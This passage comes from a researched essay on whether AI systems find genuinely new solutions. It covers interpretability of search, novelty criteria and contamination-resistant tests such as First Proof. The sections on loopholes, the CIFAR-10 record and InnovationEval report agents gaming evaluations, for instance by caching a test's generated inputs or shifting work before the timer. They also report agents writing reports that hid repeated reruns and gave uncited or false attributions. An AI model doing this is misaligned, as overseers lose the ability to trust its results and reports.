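2. It extends these pieces a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It tends to go straight on and to turn only when the way is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it, so another route can form.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

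When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels at every step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also used their account of how the network works to multiply the parameters that extend paths by 1.4, which enabled it to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on levels of 10 by 10.

This makes the earlier conclusion about search less certain. The network does build competing routes and select one, but it usually selects the route that connects a box to a target first, rather than the one with the highest predicted score. This process looks related to search, though simpler, and training produced it without any instruction to plan. The account is still incomplete because 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning.

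### Rules of thumb in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four language models, including the eight-billion-parameter Llama3-8B, do arithmetic without the kind of algorithm schoolchildren learn for each operation.

The running example in Nikankin and colleagues' study of Llama3-8B is 226 − 68 = 158. The researchers used patching to locate the parts of the model that mattered, then examined individual neurons. One neuron responds strongly to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. This alone is a poor way to subtract, but if a second neuron raises the probability of answers that end in 8, and a third does so for answers between 140 and 160, then all three raise the probability of only 158. Llama3-8B combines many such partial rules, which the researchers called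 a "bag of heuristics".

About 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. When they switched off the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on sums to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. Switching off several relevant rules at once did much more damage.

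The rules work on many different sums, so this is not pure memorisation, but they are not a general method for subtraction either. The model still makes mistakes, often because the relevant neurons give the right answer too little support. Nikankin and colleagues noted that people had defined the categories of rule, so those categories may not match the model's own structure. Llama3-8B also receives each number up to 1,000 as a single unit, rather than as the separate digits a schoolchild would work through. Models that read digits separately may use another method. The experiment also required an immediate answer, while many current systems write out their working or use a calculator.

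Language models sometimes prepare for a later word. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for internal features that represented a future word and influenced the words before it. In some Qwen-3 models, a feature for "accountant" made the model write "an" rather than "a". This ability grew with size across models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. The largest model was small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that planning grows with size than that language models can't plan far ahead.

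### Learning to search a graph

Route finding is a cleaner test, because researchers can generate as many maps as they like and know the right answer to each. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on networks of points joined by one-way connections. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next point on a path between them.

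The training data made a large difference. In randomly generated examples the goal was usually only a step or two away, and a model trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. The researchers then created a balanced set in which every distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't help. A model trained on this set solved almost every new problem of the sizes it had seen in training.

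For each point, the model stores a set of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. This is quite unlike Dijkstra's algorithm. In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, if point 1 is already linked to 3, and 3 to 5, one merge links 1 to 5. The model merges sets for all points at once, and the distance covered can double with every layer, though in practice the merges weren't always as large as possible. A model trained on distances of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

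With the number of layers fixed, the chance of successful training fell to nearly zero as the graphs grew. Bigger models didn't learn the task more reliably, and letting a model write out its search step by step didn't remove the difficulty. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training and greater size were unlikely to produce robust search, though they allowed that much larger models or a different training method might succeed.

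Later work supports the second of these exceptions. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler question of whether two points are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it when no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The model learns the exact algorithm if most training graphs are within that limit, but if most exceed it, it learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Removing the graphs that exceed the limit from training led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the algorithm.

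*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar result for depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up to try another. Two layers are enough for an efficient version, and training can produce it. Each further layer doubles how far ahead the model can check before a move. But the proof about training assumes a fixed first layer and specially designed examples, and the paper notes that large trained models seem to search more approximately. The failures Saparov and colleagues found therefore apply to particular combinations of model, data and training, and don't establish that transformers can't learn to search.

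### Why performance can't settle the question

A model can achieve a near-perfect test score without having learned a general search algorithm. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that explores a branching tree to find a goal. Training on trees one level deep can bring its success rate on such trees as close to 100% as desired, but its performance collapses on deeper ones. After further training on trees two levels deep, the model learns depth-first search and can handle deeper trees.

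Harder tests help, but a wrong answer can be misleading too, because a network may look ahead and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the winning move first at an earlier layer but not at the end. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

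The final layers had shifted towards safer moves. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. It also raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to about 92%, but caused 129 new failures.

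The preference for safety is probably a good rule of thumb in ordinary games, but BT4 shows that such rules can interfere with even a very short calculation. In one position, it gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%, lower than that of a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of BT4's own pawns that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. A hand-written search that checked every legal move would have found the checkmate with or without the pawn.

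## What counts as a new solution?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had no pretensions to "originate anything". She thought it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and no more. That included solving a formula that nobody had worked out, as long as people knew the series of operations. A route finder does something similar when it returns a new route.

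In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied that Lovelace had seen no evidence that machines could learn, but that this didn't show they couldn't. He also considered the claim that a machine can never do anything "really new". He pointed out that people can't be certain that their own work is new either, because it may have developed from what they were taught or may simply follow well-known principles.

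Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry. This is a weak reply, since a programming error can surprise its author too. His better argument was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means immediately seeing all its consequences. Chess players, for example, know the rules that determine which moves are best, but they have spent centuries looking for those moves.

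### New to the system or new to the world

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguished two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, even if many others have had it before, and historically new if nobody has had it before. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network's use of trigonometry was new only in the first sense, because mathematicians had known the formulas for centuries.

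King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, gives examples of both. BACON, an early discovery program, rediscovered known scientific laws by looking for ratios and products of measurements that stay constant. For example, Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of 5.2 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141. For the Earth both numbers are 1, so distance cubed divided by time squared is about 1 for both planets. This is Kepler's third law, from 1619. A program can find this law without having it in its code, although people must choose to give the program distances and times. Adam, a robot that King helped build, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in its own laboratory experiments. King counts the results as new scientific knowledge.

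Historical novelty has little value by itself. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared programs that language models wrote for ten machine-learning competitions with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per competition. By its measure, the models' approaches were more novel than those of medal-winning people, but they performed worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who submitted these entries after the competitions had ended and could copy whatever had worked. A textbook method would also look new if no competitor had posted it. Still, the result fits Boden's view that computers can easily produce endless new combinations, but that picking out the valuable ones is difficult.

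### Two earlier tests

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) proposed a way to tell whether a machine originates anything. Roughly, a machine passes the Lovelace Test if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. This makes sense for a hand-written program, because if the programmer of a story generator can trace every sentence to a template, then the programmer supplied the story.

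The test works badly for trained networks. Turing had already noted that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. The developers of Llama3-8B could not have traced how it subtracts 68 from 226, but its answer, 158, is not a discovery. If a general account of the training counts as an explanation, every network fails the test, because its developers know how they trained it. The researcher Mark Riedl, who designed a later version of the test, objected that the original had no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. The test also makes originality depend on whether people understand how the program works. Nanda and colleagues eventually worked out how their network adds, but that doesn't mean anyone had given it the method.

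John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, took a more practical approach. Genetic programming makes random changes to a population of programs, mixes parts of the best ones and repeats. Koza and his colleagues called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria. For example, it might qualify for a patent, merit publication whether or not a machine produced it, match a result that experts accepted as new when it first appeared, or perform comparably to people in a contest. Patent examiners and journal referees can apply such criteria without knowing how the program works.

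However, several of the criteria accept a result that only equals an old achievement. Genetic programming has recreated electronic circuits that engineers patented decades earlier. That is impressive for a search that starts from random circuits, but it would mean much less for a language model that may have read the patents. Deep Blue would also qualify because it beat Kasparov, although people wrote the rules it used to judge positions.

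### Five conditions

The case that a learned system found a new solution is convincing if the solution meets five conditions:

1. People did not supply it in the code, the data or the prompt.
2. It was not already known.
3. It is correct according to a check that is independent of the system.
4. It does the task that people intended.
5. It depends on the learned part of the system.

"Not already known" has a weak and a strong form, which correspond to Boden's two meanings. In the weak form, the solution is new to the system, so it has not been looked up online or copied from notes on an earlier attempt. AlphaZero's solutions meet this condition because it trained only on its own games and nobody supplied them. Newness is harder to establish for language models, because they train on so much text that their developers may not know which solutions it contains. Researchers therefore test them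 on unpublished problems.

In the strong form, the solution is new to the world, so no prior art (anything already published or known) contains it or its main idea. The weak form is enough to show that a system can work something out, but a claim of discovery requires the strong form. Nobody can prove that a solution meets the strong form, because a forgotten paper may always turn up.

An independent check might be a repeated experiment or a proof that other mathematicians have verified. The system's own assurance doesn't count. To find out whether the learned part matters, researchers can replace it with something simpler and see whether the system still gets the same result.

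A plain route finder's route through a newly opened district meets the first four conditions. Nobody had supplied the route or driven it before, anyone can check it with another search method, and it does the intended task unless the map omits a locked gate. But it fails the fifth, because the route finder has no learned part.

A navigation app with a trained travel-time model might meet this last condition too. To check, the developers could replace the model's predictions with the usual travel times and run the search again. If the result is the same, the training did not affect the route.

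Even a solution that meets all five conditions may be trivial. The product of two random 20-digit numbers is almost certainly new to the world, but multiplying them uses an old method. People who ask whether AI can find new solutions usually mean new methods or ideas, and it is much harder to say whether a method or idea is new.

### Solutions made from known parts

A method can be new even if all its parts are old. Boden calls this combinational creativity, and one of her examples is William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. King describes how Don Swanson, in 1986, combined published research on fish oil and blood viscosity with published research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to form a hypothesis linking fish oil to the syndrome. No earlier publication had made that link. A machine that makes the same kind of connection deserves the same credit, unless the combination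 is already standard advice.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) graded solutions by how far they departed from published work. It consists of eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while another AI system writes the code. The spam-filter examples in the table are only illustrations.

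| Grade | Meaning | Example for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach | A lower learning rate |
| Composed | Joins published components in a combination that is not in the literature, with each component essentially unchanged | A published set of features with a published way of averaging several filters |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | A published update rule with an extra term |
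| Invented | Has at least one structural component that is not in the literature | A kind of update rule that nobody has described |

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access search the literature and grade 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. None received the grade "invented". The researchers also looked at about 1,600 individual experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs, and found no inventions either.

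The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed on average less than half the computing time of the best human attempt to reach the same score. The tasks rewarded a high score within 40 hours on a single chip, which gave both people and models good reason to use methods that already work. The results therefore show that doing well on such tasks doesn't require inventions, but they are weaker evidence about whether models could produce them elsewhere. Combining known parts did seem to help. Most runs that achieved at least half the expert's efficiency ended in composed submissions, while most of the weakest runs ended in tuned ones.

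### Loopholes

Some unexpected solutions are loopholes, which score well on the objective without doing the intended task. A classic case comes from digital evolution, in which a program randomly alters simulated creatures and keeps the ones that score best. In the early 1990s the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and selected the fastest, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Some became tall towers that briefly reached a high speed by falling over. Nobody had supplied this trick, and it worked under the simulated laws of physics. Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to topple before he started measuring its speed.

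Loopholes turned out to be more common than new ideas in an audit from August 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, examined research agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments by themselves. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a search engine or training an image model. Each task came with a correct but deliberately poor starting program, an automatic scorer and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Every model attempted every task three times, and the researchers classified the best attempt of each three, 252 solutions in all:

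1. They collected the differences between the starting code and the final code, the record of changes and the agent's journal.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 read this material along with a description of the standard technique for the task. It assigned each solution to one of eight categories, and had instructions to choose an ordinary category when in doubt.
3. The researchers reviewed every solution that Opus 4.8 had labelled novel, and kept the label only if the core idea clearly went beyond established approaches to the task.

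| Category | What the solution does |
|---|---|
| Parameter tuning | Changes only numerical settings |
| Training signal or data | Changes what a model learns from or how training scores it |
| Structural swap | Replaces the poor starting method with a textbook one |
| Composition | Stacks two or more known techniques |
| Search and hard-code | Runs a search, then writes the answer it found into the program |
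| Evaluation hacking | Exploits something predictable in the test |
| Novel approach | Uses a core idea from outside the standard techniques for the task |
| Other | Incomplete or impossible to classify |

Composition was the largest category, with 111 solutions (44.0%). Only 3 (1.2%) were novel, while 16 (6.3%) exploited the evaluation.

One of the novel solutions came from the model LongCat-2.0, which had to ruin the accuracy of an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible in the classifier's stored parameters. The standard technique uses calculus to rank the bits by how much damage each would do. LongCat instead identified a few bits that act as a bottleneck for the whole network. All three novel solutions used familiar components in an unusual way, so they might have counted as composed or modified in TasteVal. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than "1.2% novel"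 and "none invented" suggest.

The audit probably underestimates novelty, because Opus 4.8 had to classify doubtful cases as ordinary and the manual review could only remove a novel label, not add one. The tasks also had well-known standard techniques, which left less room for new ones than an open scientific question would. Li and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to more open-ended discovery.

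One of the 16 loopholes involved a program that counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to make it process a million pairs as fast as possible. It worked out how the test generated its supposedly random pairs, recreated them during the untimed warm-up and stored the answers. During the timed run, the program only had to look them up. The program received a perfect score, but it would be no faster on other text.

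Li and colleagues told Opus 4.8 that such hacking is "never novel", however clever. This rule keeps loopholes from inflating the count of new ideas, but it doesn't settle whether any of the 16 tricks was new. Under the five conditions, being new is separate from doing the intended task, so a loophole can be new to the world and still fail.

The number of loopholes also depends on the test's design. GPT-5.5 alone accounted for 8 of the 16, but in TasteVal the auditors found no loopholes in the newest models' final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful prompts and to tasks that left little opportunity to cheat.

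### A speed record with both

A single attempt can contain a real improvement and several loopholes. In a popular contest, programmers try to train a network as quickly as possible to recognise small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection with 94% accuracy. The record on one particular chip was 1.98 seconds. In 2026 researchers gave the record program to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without internet access, and gave each model five attempts to beat it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found no improvement, while Fable's best program took 1.83 seconds, 7.6% less than the record.

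Fable's main idea was to start training on pictures shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, move on to 28 by 28, and use the full 32 by 32 only at the end. Small pictures take less time to process, which saved more time than the slightly longer training added. The technique is standard in similar contests with larger pictures, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Fable therefore set a new record with a known technique that was new only to this contest.

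During the attempts, the scoring program had shown an improvement of 22%, but some of this came from loopholes. Fable had moved some of the preparation to before the clock started, although the existing record counted that time. It had also added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool, and kept resubmitting programs in the hope of landing on a faster machine. The researchers removed the effect of these tricks and ran the cleaned-up program 200 times to get the 7.6% figure. In its reports, Fable called its other changes "genuine" speedups, but openly listed the early preparation among its techniques. People can therefore dispute what counts as the intended task, and it helps to write down the rules before seeing the results.

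The starting point also mattered because Fable had memorised the whole record program and the other two models had memorised an earlier record. If they had started from a slow program, a rapid improvement might have shown only good recall. The researchers ruled this out by starting all three from the record itself. All three had the same tools and only Fable beat the record, which is some evidence that the gain depended on the learned part of the system. Opus 4.8 had listed training on smaller pictures among its ideas, but dropped it after wrongly stating that a known program already did something similar.

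## How do researchers test systems on problems whose answers they cannot have seen?

Claude Fable 5 had memorised the CIFAR-10 record program before it tried to beat the record. The researchers therefore gave every model that program as its starting point. This remedy does not work for most tests, because the answer is what the model has to produce. A test is contaminated if the answer, or something close to it, is in the model's training data or can be found through its web search.

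A high score on published problems then says little about ability. Suppose a model has seen the answers to a share c of the problems and recalls all of them, and that it can solve a share s of the others for itself. Its score is

score = c + (1 − c) × s.

A model can score 85% by solving 85% of the problems without having seen any answers, or by having seen 80% of the answers and solving only a quarter of the other problems (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85). Developers could tell these cases apart if they knew what share of the answers the model had seen, but they rarely do. Searching the training data for the test questions finds exact copies but can easily miss a solution that is worded differently or attached to a slightly different problem.

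Only a system's results on problems whose answers it has not seen are evidence of whether it can find solutions for itself. Recall is still useful to somebody who needs a known proof.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

Researchers have tried several designs that push c towards zero.

| Design | What keeps the answer out | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | The people who solved them keep their solutions private | The system can reach the answer without having seen that solution | Whether it adapted a published solution to a similar problem |
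| Later discoveries | The discovery appeared after the model's training data ends | The system can match a real advance | Whether earlier papers already held most of the idea |
| Unpublished studies | The researchers have not released their findings | The system can carry out a study that experts respect | How far the verdict reflects the experts' own preferences |
| Open problems | Nobody is known to have an answer | The result is probably new to the world | How many other problems the system failed to solve |

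Tests that rely on publication dates are easy to build because new papers appear every day. LemmaBench and arXivMath both take their problems from recent papers, partly to avoid contamination, according to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026). But a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen the answer. Researchers often present an idea in talks or drafts months before the paper comes out, and each new model has more recent training data than the last.

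### First Proof, June 2026

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses unpublished problems. In February 2026 it released ten and let anybody try them for a week, without checking how much people had helped the AI systems. For the second batch the organisers did all the testing and grading themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

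1. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. They agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, unless the provider kept no record of the exchange.
2. In April the contributors tried the problems on leading public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates. A model had immediately reduced one of them to a published result, and a literature search by a model had turned up a reference that quickly settled the other. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set.
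3. Between 28 May and 1 June the organisers ran four AI systems on rented computers. Each system had one attempt at each problem and 24 hours for the whole set, with no human help.
4. Thirty referees, three for each problem, graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Two or three of them read each solution, and the organisers turned their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

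Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning code around a model that prompts it, runs its output and checks the results.

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

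Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gave the score of the best system, ProofCouncil, as "six or seven" because technical errors had kept it from answering Problem 6, which its main model solved alone. Errors also disrupted Momus's run.

Seven out of ten is hard to interpret because the organisers screened for problems that public models couldn't solve quickly. The figure therefore probably understates how often these systems would solve an ordinary short problem from a mathematician's notebook. But each problem was a precise question with a known answer and a fairly short proof, whereas mathematicians usually have to find the question first and can't be sure that a short answer exists. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet test whether AI can produce interesting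 conjectures or useful definitions.

When the systems failed, they tended to prove the routine steps in great detail and give little argument for the hardest one. For Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem.

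### A translated proof and a different route

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had recently settled a question about Möbius bands, which are strips joined at the ends after a half twist. The question, open for almost 50 years, was how short a paper strip 1 cm wide can be and still form a Möbius band. Schwartz worked on it off and on for about four years and proved that the strip must be longer than √3 cm, about 1.73 cm.

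For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that stretch and shrink in a prescribed way. His theorem doesn't cover such surfaces, so a system would have to find its own proof or realise that his article was relevant and rework the argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the article could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that somebody who didn't might need years. He wrote in advance that a correct solution unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

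Three systems solved the problem, all by reworking Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, but never cited it. UCLA's harness did much the same and cited two other papers on Möbius bands instead. GPT-5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for another part of its proof. All three passed because the organisers had told the referees not to fail a correct solution for bad citations. Although the exact answer was not online, its main idea was, and keeping a proof private can't prevent that kind of contamination.

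The second half of the problem requires a band only slightly longer than the limit, and ProofCouncil built one from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

Problem 5 was to determine whether a quantity that varies along a line, like the temperature of a rod, can settle into more than one long-run pattern of fluctuation. The quantity spreads out over time, random noise disturbs it everywhere, and it gets an extra push wherever it is exactly zero. The standard methods fail because this push is so concentrated. The three contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that there is at most one pattern.

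The contributors had shown, roughly, that solutions with different starting points come to behave alike in the long run. ProofCouncil proved a stronger result, that over any finite time an outcome with no chance of occurring without the push still has no chance with it. A classical argument then gave the answer. ProofCouncil and the contributors both used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, but in different ways. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless and called it novel. By TasteVal's grades it might count only as "composed" or "modified". Still, it is much better evidence than Problem 2 that a system found its own solution, since the referees knew the field, had the human proof for comparison and recognised no source for the approach.

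The other three systems failed on Problem 5. GPT-5.5 Pro produced a supposedly complete proof, but it misquoted a known result, treating something true "almost everywhere" as true everywhere. The error hid the central difficulty, and a non-expert would probably have missed the mistake.

Problem 3 falls in between. It starts with a set of weights that add up to 1. A coin is tossed for each weight, with probability p of heads. The problem is to find the values of p for which the weights whose coins land heads total at least p, with probability at least p. The contributors linked this problem to a conjecture almost 40 years old, which let them settle every p up to 10^−46. ProofCouncil did not find the link, but it proved the inequality for other values, p = 2/k for whole numbers k from 6 upwards, a result the referees believed to be new.

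### First Proof, October 2026

The third batch had ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra along with other models, answered nine correctly for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone, queried once per problem, answered seven correctly for $36 in total. Humanize, a harness built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000, and all of its solutions contained major errors. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also lists entries from Anthropic, with a harness called Siege, and from another team, with one called MerLean. Together, the five systems solved all ten problems.

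The organisers began deducting points for wrong answers, so a system scored better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong answer, and Siege left some problems unanswered. The referees also began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They found adequate citations in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and in only four of GPT-6 Astra's, so at least three of Astra's seven correct answers did not properly credit earlier work. Attribution was better than in June, according to First Proof, but the missing citations still make it difficult for a reader to tell which ideas are new.

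The rise since June is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each improved by two problems, but the problems, the length limit and the scoring had all changed. Scores on ten problems also vary a lot by chance. A system that solves 80% of such problems on average would get nine or ten right in 38% of batches and seven or fewer in 32%. The gap between seven and zero is far too large to be due to chance.

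Some systems could search the web, and in June the test computers could download papers. The systems couldn't find the contributors' proofs online, but they could find related ones, so the scores measure a mixture of searching and solving, which mathematicians also combine in their work.

The organisers published each batch with its solutions, so a batch can test only models and systems that haven't seen them. Later scores also need the same kind of referee to be comparable. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their harness, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems, including Problem 4, on which none of the four original systems made substantial progress. But a language model judged these proofs, and one of the ten passes was for a partial answer. Jiang and colleagues distinguish such verdicts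 from expert validation.

### Rediscovering a recent training method

The institute Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether agents can match a discovery in AI research that came out too late for their training data. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as the discovery to match. They asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access.

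Each agent's score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing technique that it achieved. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that reached 51.5 would get 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its score could generously be put at 35%, but its technique slowed training considerably, and the 15% figure compares the two methods after similar amounts of time. Fable's technique brought no improvement.

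Both models wrote reports suggesting that they had invented something, but they had actually rerun nearly identical experiments so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Fable wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Owen and Bye could not rely on the reports, so they had to check every result.

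By the time the researchers finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in connection with its method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. The task had measured discovery in an earlier model but measured mostly memory in this one, so rising scores over time may not mean that models have become better at inventing methods.

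In the contaminated runs, Astra didn't fully match SDPO even though it knew the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Putting an idea into practice is evidently hard in itself, so a system could score low on the original test because it executed a good idea poorly, not only because it lacked ideas.

The comparison with people is also a little harsh on the models. Epoch picked SDPO because it had worked, and nobody knows how many human teams looked for such a method and found nothing. A single target also can't show how the models would do on others. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five conference papers, split into 39 smaller tasks. It gives agents each paper's data, scoring program and baseline methods, but not its proposed method. The papers are public, however, so any model trained since they came out may already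 know that method.

### Judging agents on unpublished studies

InnovationEval gave the agents a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, gave the questions to agents, and had the same researchers review the agents' papers.

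The agents had six days, open web access and $3,000 to spend on model use, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents abandoned them early, often after a quick test on poor or artificial data. Within a day, the agents had given up their most ambitious aims. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent.

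This design has an advantage over First Proof because it tests judgment as well as technique, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. But its results are easier to dispute, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Both reviewers, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, also co-wrote the study, and the sample was only two papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that some of their team are known for publicly doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. The results are best read as a careful description of how two attempts went wrong, and can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

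### Problems nobody has solved

Testing systems on open problems reduces the risk of contamination, because these problems have no known answers. Epoch AI maintains a benchmark of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which its staff discuss in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. But some problems are considered open only because people have lost track of the answer, as with several Erdős problems in October 2025. Researchers also learn little from a failure, because the problem may be too hard for anyone to solve at present.

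Reports of success are also hard to interpret because people choose which results to announce. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried others without success, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If it had tried 12 problems in total, its success rate would be 83%, and if it had tried 200, 5%. The total doesn't change the value of the ten proofs, but it matters to a mathematician estimating the chance of success on the next problem. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* tests models on conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, so that failures count as well.

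### Checking for prior art

All these designs control what the system has seen, but someone must also search the prior art before claiming that a solution is new to the world. Experts do this best, but even they don't know all the earlier work. The contributors of First Proof's Problem 1 took several days to find their answer. A referee then pointed out that a specialist who knew certain earlier papers could have solved the problem in a few hours. Two AI solutions closely resembled the arguments in those papers without citing them, which only a referee who had read the papers could notice.

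AI systems now generate ideas faster than experts can check them, so many research agents include an automatic novelty check. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each of 95 recent papers into four new-looking research proposals, some lightly reworded and others given a different motivation and starting point. Each check received one of the 380 proposals and a list of up to 20 papers. It should reject the proposal when the list includes the original paper, and accept it when the researchers remove that paper.

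The checks were also run on 400 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 had generated from older papers. Researchers later published each of these ideas at least in part, so rejecting one is a false alarm.

| Check | Caught, with the original on the list | Wrongly rejected, with the original removed | Rejected ideas that people later published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
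| AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 99.7% | 10% | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
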